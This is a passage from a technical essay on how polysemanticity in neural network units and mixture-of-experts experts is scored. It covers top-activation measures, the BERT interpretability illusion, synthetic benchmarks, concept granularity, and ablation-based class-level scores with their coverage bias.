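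Precision can also be misleading. Unit fc6.1199 had a precision of 0.98 and a selectivity index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch images did not activate it at all, and more than 120,000 images in total did. Gale and colleagues report that even at the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, over 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else.

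That figure is high largely because monarchs are rare. They make up 0.17% of the images, so a threshold that let through every monarch and only a tenth of the other images would still give 98% false alarms. False alarms also don't show that a unit is polysemantic, because a unit that detected only orange and black patterns would respond to many things besides monarchs. Gale and colleagues suggest that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes.

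The results do show that the images that activate a unit most strongly can come mostly from one class even if the unit isn't a good detector of that class. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting polysemantic neurons, has a criterion that accounts for this. The inputs that strongly activate a neuron should share a concept, and inputs with that concept should strongly activate the neuron.

Agreement is closer in more recent comparisons. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) scores a sparse autoencoder's units without a separate embedding model. It lists the units active on each image and compares the lists. If units 1, 2 and 3 are active on one image and units 2, 3 and 4 on another, the images share two of the four units active on either, so their similarity is 0.5. A unit's score is the average similarity between the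 images that activate it.

For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the correlation with the MonoSemanticity score exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. The correlation varied more for CLIP. But some of this agreement comes from how the MonoSemanticity score was computed. Filus and Pokuciński used the same model whose activations the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct, so images with similar embeddings will tend to activate similar sets of units.

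Even so, the scores gave conflicting results for some units. One DINOv3 unit responded to animals, textures, boats and food, and another to islands and musical instruments. The new score was lower for the first unit, while the MonoSemanticity score was lower for the second.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) checks a monosemanticity score against language model neurons that sparse probes had already identified as monosemantic. Their scores differed clearly from those of ten randomly chosen neurons. This is a fairly easy test, since a score could separate the extremes and still rank the neurons in between badly.

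### Other datasets and the middle of the range

A score can also change with the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most.

On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. On novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked consistent, so someone who saw only one would probably have called the neuron monosemantic. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the collections.

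Random directions in the same layer looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear theme among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and nearby sentences within a region tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction often lie close together, so they share a theme even if the direction has no consistent meaning.

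Combining the collections would not necessarily fix this. When the researchers compared the top ten activations from pairs of collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten top sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A combined top ten would then contain nothing from the weaker collection and would miss its theme, which would appear only in the middle of the neuron's activation range.

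The inputs that activate a unit most strongly are also a tiny share of all the inputs that activate it. For AlexNet's unit fc6.1199, the top 60 images are about 0.05% of the images with a non-zero activation. If a second concept activated a unit half as strongly as the first but a hundred times as often, it could account for most of the unit's activity yet never appear among the top images.

One can test the whole range by sorting the sentences by activation, dividing them into fifths, and counting how often a word appears in each fifth. If the counts rise or fall steadily, the word is related to the neuron's activation at every level. Within single collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found such a trend for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in four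 independent collections, so BERT seems to have some directions with a stable meaning.

Later studies only partly address the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that predict a particular next token and reports that the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied text collection, but it leaves weaker activations for future work. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a vision-language model a neuron's top 20 images and tests whether it can pick out five more activating images from a set of ten. The five correct images are the next strongest, and the other five come from the bottom half of the activations, so the test skips everything between the 25th strongest image and the median.

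### Units with known answers

Researchers can work around the lack of a known correct answer by building data from features they chose. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made a large artificial dataset for testing sparse autoencoders. Its features are correlated, form hierarchies and are in superposition, and the correct activation of every feature is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that benchmarks based on real language models are too noisy to show which autoencoder design is better.

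Tests on this dataset show that explained variance, a common measure of an autoencoder's quality, can miss differences in how well autoencoders recover the true features. Explained variance measures how well an autoencoder reproduces the original activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned feature. Three autoencoders explained almost the same share of the variance, between 0.889 and 0.897, but their average similarities to the true features were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.64.

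*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the same idea to benchmarks. It includes 35 trained autoencoders, damaged ones with randomized weights or shuffled outputs, and a perfect one built from the true features. A benchmark meant to measure feature recovery should rank the perfect autoencoder highest and the damaged ones lowest.

Planted features can also test whether a score takes intermediate activations into account. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give a language model a description of a feature and three inputs with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them by activation. The score is the share of questions in which the model ranks all three correctly.

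One test used 80 synthetic features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the high and medium activations. The new score rated the correct description higher for all 80. An older method that predicts the size of the activation did so for 67, and methods that check only whether the feature fires did so for at most 22. The test targets the weakness that the new score was designed to fix, so this ranking isn't surprising, but it shows how often a yes-or-no score can miss errors about activation size.

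Zhang and Wang also used known concepts to check a finding about real language models. In a sample of autoencoders, the features with the largest share of the total activation had slightly less accurate descriptions than the rest, with 61.8% of orderings correct compared with 64.1% for the other features. In 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, the dominant features were also less likely to fire within a single known concept. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the language model judging the descriptions produced the original result.

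#### Mixing two clean units

Combining two monosemantic units also gives a known answer. Dreyer and colleagues did this with images for the control questions in their user study, and the same method could test a score directly. The SemanticLens polysemanticity score would pass easily, since two equal groups of unrelated images score close to 1.

A harder test would combine the two neurons' activations instead of their images. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and the other to cars, both with activations between 8 and 10, and a new unit's activation is the dog neuron's plus half the car neuron's. Dogs then activate the new unit at 8 to 10 and cars at 4 to 5. If the dataset contains at least 20 dogs, the top 20 images are all dogs, and the score is about as low as the dog neuron's, even though the new unit was built to respond to both dogs and cars. Mixing the images directly can't reveal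 this failure, because it guarantees that the set contains both concepts.

Known answers are limited mainly because they come from the researchers' assumptions. A score that works on planted linear features may still fail on a real network that represents features differently.

### Human judgement and sanity checks

People's judgements are the obvious standard for a score meant to capture what people find interpretable. But the user studies of the SemanticLens and MonoSemanticity scores tested only judgements of the top images.

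People also see patterns that aren't there. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences, and they disagreed about another 38%. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they reported, with one reporting 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two sanity checks for measures of how well a text description fits a neuron. Neither check needs human raters. Both start with a correct description and a list of the inputs it covers. The missing labels test removes half of those inputs at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the description too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

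Suppose a neuron activates on images of two dogs and a cat, but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If raters see only the images that activate it, "pet" and "animal" both fit perfectly. Intersection over union also takes the other images into account. It divides the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

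Of 18 measures, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The share of active inputs that fit the description, which is what raters usually judge, failed the extra labels test every time. Correlation, which passed with uniformly sampled inputs, failed when half of the sample came from the inputs with the strongest activations.

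Rare concepts cause many of the failures. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 10,000 inputs. If a description misses five of them, its accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because it is still right about all the inactive inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues required a fall of more than 0.001, so accuracy fails the test here.

A measure can pass the tests without being a polysemanticity score. Oikarinen and colleagues allow descriptions such as "water OR river" and model a polysemantic neuron as one that activates on any of several concepts. For a neuron that responds to dogs and cars, "dog" is then too narrow, but "dog or car" fits perfectly. A high score means that a description is accurate, but we still have to decide whether it names one concept or two.

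### Which concepts count?

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on how finely our list of concepts is divided. A unit that responds to all wheeled vehicles is monosemantic if the list has one entry for them and polysemantic if it has separate entries for buses, tractors and bicycles.

In a hypothetical dataset, 1,000 equally common classes can be merged into ten groups of 100, one of which is wheeled vehicles. The first unit in the table below has an activation of 10 on every wheeled vehicle. The second has an activation of 10 on one class of duck and one class of tractor. Both have an activation of 0 on everything else.

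| Measure | Vehicle unit, 10 classes | Vehicle unit, 1,000 classes | Duck–tractor unit, 10 classes | Duck–tractor unit, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes that activate the unit | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Largest share of active images from one class | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

The vehicle unit looks more monosemantic on all three measures when there are ten classes, but the duck–tractor unit does when there are 1,000. The activations are the same, so the choice of class list can reverse a ranking as well as shift the scores. Real label sets have the same problem. ImageNet, for example, has three classes for buses (school bus, trolleybus and minibus).

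The list also determines what kind of thing counts as a concept. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied words with several meanings, such as "bank", in nine language models. Two uses of the same word with different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than two different words with the same meaning. About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form.

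Ait Hou and Hwa argue that a neuron responding to the word "bank" in both senses should not count as evidence of superposition. Such a neuron is polysemantic if the list contains only meanings, and monosemantic if it also contains words. The 57% is not a general error rate, because all the inputs contained ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for word form in GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons were no longer flagged, although they consider this a conservative estimate.

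#### Is there a natural grain?

Researchers disagree about whether there is a single right grain. Zhang and Wang assume that each layer has an appropriate number of concepts. On their account, an autoencoder with fewer features than this number must miss or merge some concepts, and one with more must have unused or duplicate features. But they don't say how to find the number for a real model, and they acknowledge that evidence for monosemanticity depends on the chosen grain.

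Gurnee and colleagues instead ask whether the things that activate a neuron are related. They call a neuron "faceted" if it responds to knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it responds to dice and poetry. This would make the vehicle unit faceted under either list. However, they admit that "shared meaning" is subjective and leave a formal definition to future work. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also notes that the two kinds of neuron can't always be separated, because a higher-level concept may cover several lower-level ones.

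Concepts may also lack sharp boundaries. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes a neuron that responds to underwater images, which a clustering method separated into scenes such as coral and pictures of scuba divers. The paper suggests that concepts may be better viewed as varying continuously. If so, the number of concepts counted depends partly on where the method divides them.

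Another possibility is that the right concepts are the model's rather than ours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines concepts so that they need not have a natural human description. If later layers always treated buses and tractors alike, that would be a reason to count them as one concept for the model, even if we label them differently. But the inputs that activate a unit can't show this on their own, because it depends on what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

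Planted features don't identify a single correct grain either, even when all of them are known. In a hierarchy like the one in SynthSAEBench, a broad feature and its narrower subtypes can all be true features, so a unit for the broad feature and a unit for one subtype would both match the answer key. Researchers can at least compute a score at several grains, for example with coarse and fine clusterings of a vocabulary, and check whether the ranking of units holds.

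## How is an expert scored by removing it?

The inputs that activate a unit show when it responds, but not whether the network depends on it. Researchers can test that by ablating the unit and measuring what the network gets wrong without it. The expert score that uses this method follows similar work on single units in image classifiers.

### Single units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers by fixing their activations at zero. They found that the networks did not depend more on units with a high class selectivity index than on other units. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective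 units tended to do less damage. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

Morcos and colleagues measured damage to the network's overall performance. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured it for each class separately and found that removing one unit can barely change overall accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy on some classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one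 class by over 10 points.

These losses barely affect overall accuracy because it is an average over all the classes. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points (50/365). The two studies are therefore compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the overall damage from removing it, but a reasonably good predictor of the largest loss in any single class.

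To check whether removing *any* direction would do the same, they randomly rotated a layer's activations and removed one coordinate of the result. This did less damage to individual classes than removing a unit.

The largest loss in a single class shows how much a unit matters to some class, but not how many classes it matters to. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units were important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none. A score for polysemanticity has to distinguish units that matter to many classes from those that matter to a few.

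### From units to experts

In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues built such a score for experts. They designed a mixture-of-experts layer whose experts share most of their parameters, which makes it practical to have thousands of them. Each expert is a single weight matrix, so it has no hidden neurons of its own. The router gives the experts weights that add up to 1, and many can be exactly zero. Oldfield and colleagues put this layer at or near the end of two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), and trained them further on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

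For each expert, Oldfield and colleagues first looked at a random sample of images for which the router gave that expert a weight of at least 0.5. In a layer with 32 experts, one expert processed alligators, limousines and a quilt. In a layer with 256, many experts seemed to process images from only a single class or broader category. The researchers treat these impressions as hypotheses, because an expert can process images of a class without helping the model recognize them.

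Other studies support their caution. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's activations, which class would lose the most accuracy if they removed it. On units from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right about 39% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested four statistics used to decide which experts to delete from language models, such as how often the router selects an expert. At each of 200 token positions, the researchers ranked the active experts by one of these statistics, then removed the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked expert in turn. If the statistic reflected importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should have done more damage, but it did not reliably do so for any of the four statistics in any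 of the 15 layers tested (five in each of three models). The margins of error were wide enough that weak relationships may exist, but how often the router selects an expert on average is clearly a poor substitute for removing the expert and measuring the effect.

#### The procedure

Oldfield and colleagues score each expert $n$ as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy $y_c$ on every ImageNet class $c$.
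2. Set the expert's weight matrix to zero and leave everything else unchanged, including the router's weights.
3. Measure the accuracy on every class again, and call it $y'_c$.
4. Compute the relative loss for each class,
$$d_c=\frac{y_c-y'_c}{y_c}.$$
5. Find the class $k$ with the largest loss, and compute the distance between the list of losses and the pattern in which class $k$ loses everything and no other class loses anything:
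$$p=\lVert \mathbf d-\mathbf e_k\rVert_2=\sqrt{(1-d_k)^2+\sum_{c\neq k}d_c^2}.$$

The list $\mathbf d$ is the expert's difference vector, and $\mathbf e_k$ has a 1 for class $k$ and a 0 for every other class. The distance $p$ is the expert's class-level polysemanticity, so a lower value means a more monosemantic expert. Oldfield and colleagues average $p$ over the experts whose removal changes the accuracy of at least one class. This average fell as they increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,024.

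A class whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a relative loss of 0.25. Zhou and colleagues would have recorded this as a drop of 20 percentage points. Dividing by the original accuracy puts easy and hard classes on the same scale, but it makes the results for hard classes more sensitive to single images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If the model originally got 40 of them right, each of those it gets wrong after the removal adds 0.025 to $d_c$, compared with 0.2 if it originally got only five right.

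#### What setting an expert to zero does

The result of an ablation can depend a good deal on the replacement value. When Morcos and colleagues fixed units at their average activation, the network's performance fell more than when they fixed them at zero. Zero is a natural choice for an expert, because an expert also contributes nothing when the router gives it no weight.

But the other experts do not take over the missing weight. If the removed expert had a weight of 0.9 for an image, the rest still have only 0.1 between them. In a final layer, scaling their weights back up to 1 would not change the prediction, because it would multiply every class's score by the same factor. But if the removed expert had all the weight, every class gets a score of zero and the prediction is arbitrary. The model would then fail on that image whatever the expert computed, so identical experts could all get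 perfect scores if the router sent each of them a different class.

#### Classes as a stand-in for concepts

Oldfield and colleagues would have liked to test finer properties, such as particular textures, but ImageNet has no labels for them, so they used its classes as an "(imperfect) proxy".

This proxy can make a unit look more or less polysemantic than it is. One of Zhou and colleagues' units responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it significantly damages the classes for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Judged by the class list, the unit serves three unrelated things, although a person looking at the images would probably name one. Conversely, an expert that detects both stripes and dry grassland might affect only the zebra class, and so look monosemantic.

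The score also doesn't account for how closely related the classes are. Suppose removing an expert leaves the model unable to recognize any of ImageNet's three bus classes. The expert's score is $\sqrt{0+1+1}=1.41$, the same as if the three classes were a bus, a duck and a teapot. If the three bus classes were merged into one, the score would be 0.

### Strength and breadth in one number

The values below are hand calculations from the formula, not results from the paper. In each case, all other classes keep their accuracy.

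| What happens when the expert is removed | Class-level polysemanticity |
|---|---|
| One class loses all its accuracy | 0 |
| One class loses half | 0.50 |
| Two classes lose half each | 0.71 |
| One class loses 20% | 0.80 |
| Ten classes lose 10% each | 0.95 |
| Two classes lose all their accuracy | 1.00 |

An expert that affects a single class can score anywhere from 0 to almost 1, depending on how much its removal lowers that class's accuracy. An expert whose removal lowers one class's accuracy by 20% gets a worse score than one whose removal halves the accuracy of two classes, even though it affects fewer classes. The score therefore depends on both how strongly an expert affects classes and how many it affects.

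For an expert that affects $m$ classes equally, with each losing a share $s$, the formula becomes

$$p=\sqrt{(1-s)^2+(m-1)s^2}.$$

With one class, the score is $1-s$, so a stronger effect always gives a lower (better) score. With two equally affected classes, the score falls until each loses half, then rises. A two-class expert gets 0.82 whether removing it makes each class lose 20% or 80%.

Low scores are much easier to interpret than high ones. If an expert scores 0.3, it must be responsible for at least 70% of the accuracy on its main class, and removing it can't have lowered accuracy on any other class by more than 30%. But a score of 0.95 could come from very different experts, such as one whose removal lowers accuracy by 5% on a single class and one whose removal lowers it by 10% on each of ten classes.

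The score can also go far above 1. If removing one expert made the model fail on all 1,000 classes, that expert would score $\sqrt{999}=31.6$. It would raise the average over 100 experts by about 0.3, which is as large as the difference in score between losing half of a class and losing 20% of it.

Because the score mixes strength and breadth, differences between designs can be hard to interpret. Oldfield and colleagues tried two functions for turning the router's scores into weights: softmax, which gives every expert some weight, and entmax, which can set most weights to zero. With large numbers of experts, entmax gave a lower average score, and they conclude that it produces more monosemantic experts. That may be right, but entmax could also lower the score by making each removal do more damage, because when most weights are zero, the remaining ones have to be larger. If removing an expert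 made its only class lose half its accuracy instead of 20%, the expert's score would improve from 0.80 to 0.50, even though it still served one class.

### Counting classes separately

One way to measure breadth alone is the effective number of classes. When no class improves, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_c d_c\right)^2}{\sum_c d_c^2}.$$

If the loss is split equally among $m$ classes, the result is $m$, whatever the size of the loss. If one class accounts for 80% of the total loss and another for 20%, the result is $1/(0.64+0.04)=1.47$, which is below 2 because the second class is affected less. The six experts in the table above get 1, 1, 2, 1, 10 and 2, so all three single-class experts now score as equally monosemantic.

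This measure ignores how large an expert's effect is. An expert whose removal makes the model misclassify just one image gets a perfect 1, the same score as an expert whose removal leaves the model unable to recognize that image's class at all. If removing an expert has no effect, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

The effective number of classes is also much more sensitive to many tiny losses than class-level polysemanticity is. Suppose removing an expert halves the accuracy on one class. If 100 other classes also each lose one of their 40 correctly classified images, the effective number of classes rises from 1 to 28.8. Class-level polysemanticity rises only from 0.50 to 0.56, because squaring makes small losses almost disappear. The 100 lost images should count if they reveal a weak general function, but not if they reflect only the usual disturbance from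 changing a network.

It therefore makes sense to report the effective number of classes with a measure of strength, such as the largest loss $d_k$, so that a weak specialist and a strong generalist can't get the same result. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two such properties for groups of neurons. A group is important if removing it harms performance, and coherent if its neurons are consistently associated with some feature of the input. The groups found by clustering were reliably more coherent than random groups, but only for features other than the class label. A score based on classes might have missed that specialization, and Oldfield and colleagues cite this paper when they call classes a proxy.

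### What to do about classes that improve

Removing a unit can also raise accuracy. Zhou and colleagues saw slight gains in a few classes that had no meaningful connection to what the unit responded to. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes earlier work in which overall accuracy stayed the same because gains in some classes offset losses in others. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), removing the expert that contributed least to arithmetic raised a language model's accuracy on a set of maths problems slightly above its original 65%.

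Class-level polysemanticity squares every entry, so it penalizes a gain as heavily as a loss of the same size. Gains can also be larger than losses, because a class can lose at most all of its accuracy but can double or triple it. Suppose removing an expert makes the model fail on every husky but raises its accuracy on wolves from 10% to 30%, because it no longer mistakes them for huskies. The relative loss is 1 for huskies and −2 for wolves. The score is 2, twice that of an expert that two whole classes depend on, although this expert supports only one. The effective number of classes is $(1-2)^2/(1+4)=0.2$, which makes no sense as a count of classes.

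The simplest fix is to set negative entries, which are gains, to zero. The husky expert then gets the ideal values on the two measures, 0 and 1. Taking absolute values instead would count every class the expert influences and give an effective number of 1.8. For measuring polysemanticity, setting gains to zero seems better. A classifier gives each image only one label, so a gain for wolves may come from the same change that causes the loss for huskies, and counting it as a second function would count that change twice. The gains should still be reported in a separate column, because otherwise an expert that mostly does harm would look like one that does nothing.

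Setting gains to zero can inflate the effective number of classes, though. Some images lie so close to the border between two classes that almost any change to the network can change how they are classified. If 50 classes each gain one such image and another 50 each lose one, overall accuracy doesn't change. After the gains are set to zero, the 50 small losses still count toward the effective number of classes, even though almost any change to the network could have caused similar ones.

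### Comparing with other removals

A control helps to separate effects specific to an expert from those that any removal would cause. Hod and colleagues compared each group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Class-level polysemanticity includes no such comparison, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Suppose the model classifies 40 images correctly in every class, and removing an expert makes it misclassify 20 of those images in total. The expert scores 0.50 if all 20 belong to one class and 0.98 if each belongs to a different class. So for an expert with an effect of this size, scattered, unrelated errors would produce a score near 1.

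In large language models, comparing the result with the effect of removing other experts can change the conclusion. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) presents a method for finding the experts a model needs to answer a particular question. Switching off those experts did considerably more damage than switching off the same number of randomly chosen ones. But switching off the random experts also had a noticeable effect, so the raw damage would have overstated how specific the chosen experts were. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a less clear result. Removing a single expert linked to a concept, such as religion or clock times, did not reliably hurt the model on that concept more than removing a matched control expert.

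That result may mean that the other experts compensated for the missing one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that removing single units can mislead for this reason. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy on a class depended on several units.

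Sharing can also distort an expert's score. Suppose two experts both recognize only huskies, and with either one removed, the model still recognizes 80% of the huskies it got right before. Each expert then scores 0.80. If only one expert recognized huskies, the model would recognize none without it, so that expert would score 0. The effective number of classes is 1 in both cases, so researchers have to remove the experts together to detect the sharing.

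Engmann and colleagues removed several experts at once from OLMoE, a language model that uses eight of its 64 experts per layer for each token. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 8% or less. In the last layer, it fell by about 35%. Even there, the probability barely changed for the typical token, but for the worst-affected 5% it fell to less than a tenth of its original value. As with the bed unit, the damage was concentrated in a few cases, which an average does not show.

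## What is missed when only experts that change accuracy are counted?

Oldfield and colleagues report the average class-level polysemanticity of the experts in a layer. A footnote explains that the average includes an expert only if removing it alone changes the accuracy of at least one class. The average's coverage is the share of the layer's experts that it includes.

The comparison of entmax with softmax uses the same rule, but the paper's bar charts of individual experts use a stricter one. For each layer, they show the first four experts in numerical order whose removal changes some class's accuracy by at least 0.5. Using numerical order prevents the researchers from hand-picking examples, but the charts include only experts with a strong effect, so readers can't tell how common such experts are. About half of the experts would qualify if the fourth one shown were number 8, but only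 about one in ten if it were number 40.

### Nobody has reported the coverage

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* gives no count of the omitted experts for any layer size between 32 and 1,024. Its project page doesn't either, and the README of an early code release covers only the layer itself.

The footnote refers readers to an appendix on expert load, which is a different quantity. An expert's load is the number of training images for which the router gives that expert a weight of at least 0.5. Oldfield and colleagues plot load for final layers trained on top of CLIP and describe its spread over experts as relatively uniform, though some experts have a load of zero.

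Load can't substitute for coverage. An expert that never gets a weight above 0.4 has a load of zero, but its contribution may still determine which of two nearly tied classes ranks first. Another expert may have a weight of 0.9 on hundreds of images, yet removing it may not change accuracy, because the remaining experts would rank the same class first. Since the weights add up to 1, an image that three experts share equally doesn't add to any expert's load.

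### Why leave any experts out?

It is sensible to exclude some experts. If removing an expert changes nothing, its difference vector is all zeros, so all 1,000 classes tie for the largest loss, and the distance to the pattern "one class wholly lost" is exactly 1 for every class. This score of 1 doesn't show what the expert does, and it is the same score given to an expert whose removal causes two classes to be wholly lost. Including 500 idle experts would therefore pull a layer's average towards 1.

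However, a zero difference vector doesn't prove that an expert is idle.

#### Duplicates

In a hypothetical final layer, experts A and B are identical, and both recognize trams and teapots. For images of either class, the router gives A and B a weight of 0.4 each and a third expert 0.2. On a tram image, A and B each give "tram" a score of 10, while the third expert gives "bus" a score of 5. All other scores are zero.

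| Experts removed | Score for "tram" | Score for "bus" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | Tram |
| A or B alone | 4 | 1 | Tram |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Bus |

If the same is true for teapots, removing either expert alone leaves accuracy unchanged, so the average excludes both. Yet together they handle two unrelated classes, and each is polysemantic in the ordinary sense.

Some duplication among experts is plausible because Oldfield and colleagues initialize them as noisy copies of one weight matrix. The noise is large, with a standard deviation equal to the mean. For the layer design in their polysemanticity results, this works out to an initial cosine similarity of about 0.5 between any two experts, compared with roughly 0 for matrices drawn independently. Training may well make the experts less similar, but the paper doesn't measure how similar they end up.

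*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* reports some evidence that a language model has redundant experts. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic, about 27% of the total, lowered accuracy on maths problems by 14%. Removing a single high-contributing expert lowered it by a similar amount. But some of the 70 may do work that maths problems don't require.

#### Scores that change without changing the winner

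Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score. An expert can therefore shift hundreds of scores and still have a difference vector of zero.

In a hypothetical example, two experts each serve a different set of 300 classes, and removing either one lowers the right class's score by 2 on every image of its classes. In the first expert's classes, the right class leads by 3 points, so the model still classifies the images correctly and the expert is left out of the average. In the second expert's classes, the lead is only 1 point, so the model fails on all 300 and the expert scores $\sqrt{299}=17.3$. The two experts have equally large and broad effects on the class scores, but whether each one counts, and how high it scores, depends on a lead that the rest of the network helps to create.

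Changes can also cancel within a class. If removing an expert makes the model misclassify one husky and correctly classify another, accuracy on huskies stays the same. The footnote's rule therefore excludes this expert, even though the project page says the average covers experts with "any non-zero effect on class predictions", which would include it.

#### One image is enough

With 50 test images per class, an expert can be included in the average because of a single image. Suppose the model classifies 40 images of a class correctly, and removing an expert makes it misclassify one of them. The expert scores 0.975 and counts as much as an expert that a whole class depends on. An expert whose removal lets the model classify one more image correctly scores 1.025 and is also included.

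The size of the test set therefore affects coverage. Suppose removing each expert in a layer turns a correct prediction into a wrong one for one image in 100,000, with the errors falling at random. On a test set of 50,000 images, about 39% of these experts would have at least one error and be included in the average. On a test set of 500,000, over 99% of the same experts would.

### When does exclusion exaggerate the fall?

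To see how the omitted experts could affect the reported fall between 32 and 1,024 experts, let $C$ be the coverage, $\bar p$ the reported average, and $q$ the average that the omitted experts would get if a better test could detect what they do. The average over the whole layer is then

$$P = C\,\bar p+(1-C)\,q,$$

so leaving experts out lowers the average by $(1-C)(q-\bar p)$. With subscripts for the small and the large layer, the reported fall exceeds the full one by

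$$(1-C_{\text{large}})(q_{\text{large}}-\bar p_{\text{large}})-(1-C_{\text{small}})(q_{\text{small}}-\bar p_{\text{small}}).$$

Counting only experts that change accuracy can make polysemanticity appear to fall more steeply than it does. This happens, for example, if the omitted experts are more polysemantic than the counted ones and make up a growing share of the layer.

In the invented cases below, the reported average always falls from 0.90 with 32 experts to 0.60 with 1,024, a fall of 0.30.

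| Coverage, 32 → 1,024 experts | Average of the omitted experts | Average over all experts | Full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% → 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.92 | Rise of 0.02 |
| 90% → 90% | 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.64 | Fall of 0.27 |
| 100% → 20% | 0.60 | 0.90 → 0.60 | Fall of 0.30 |
| 50% → 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.60 | Fall of 0.35 |
| 100% → 20% | 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.44 | Fall of 0.46 |

In the first case, the fall occurs only among the roughly 200 experts counted in the average, which are a fifth of the larger layer. In the last case, the omitted experts are less polysemantic than the counted ones, perhaps because they are duplicated specialists, so the reported fall is too small.

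The direction of this effect can also change if the averages are above 1, which is likely when each expert serves many classes. For example, if the average falls from 3.0 to 1.2 while coverage drops from 100% to 20%, giving the omitted experts a score of 1 would lower the second average to 1.04. Excluding them therefore makes the fall look slightly less steep.

Without knowing the coverage, we can't tell the direction of the bias. If coverage is high, the bias must be small. For example, if 98% of experts were included and their average was 0.60, the average over all experts would be between 0.59 and 0.61, assuming each omitted expert scored between 0 and 1. With 20% coverage, it could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.92.

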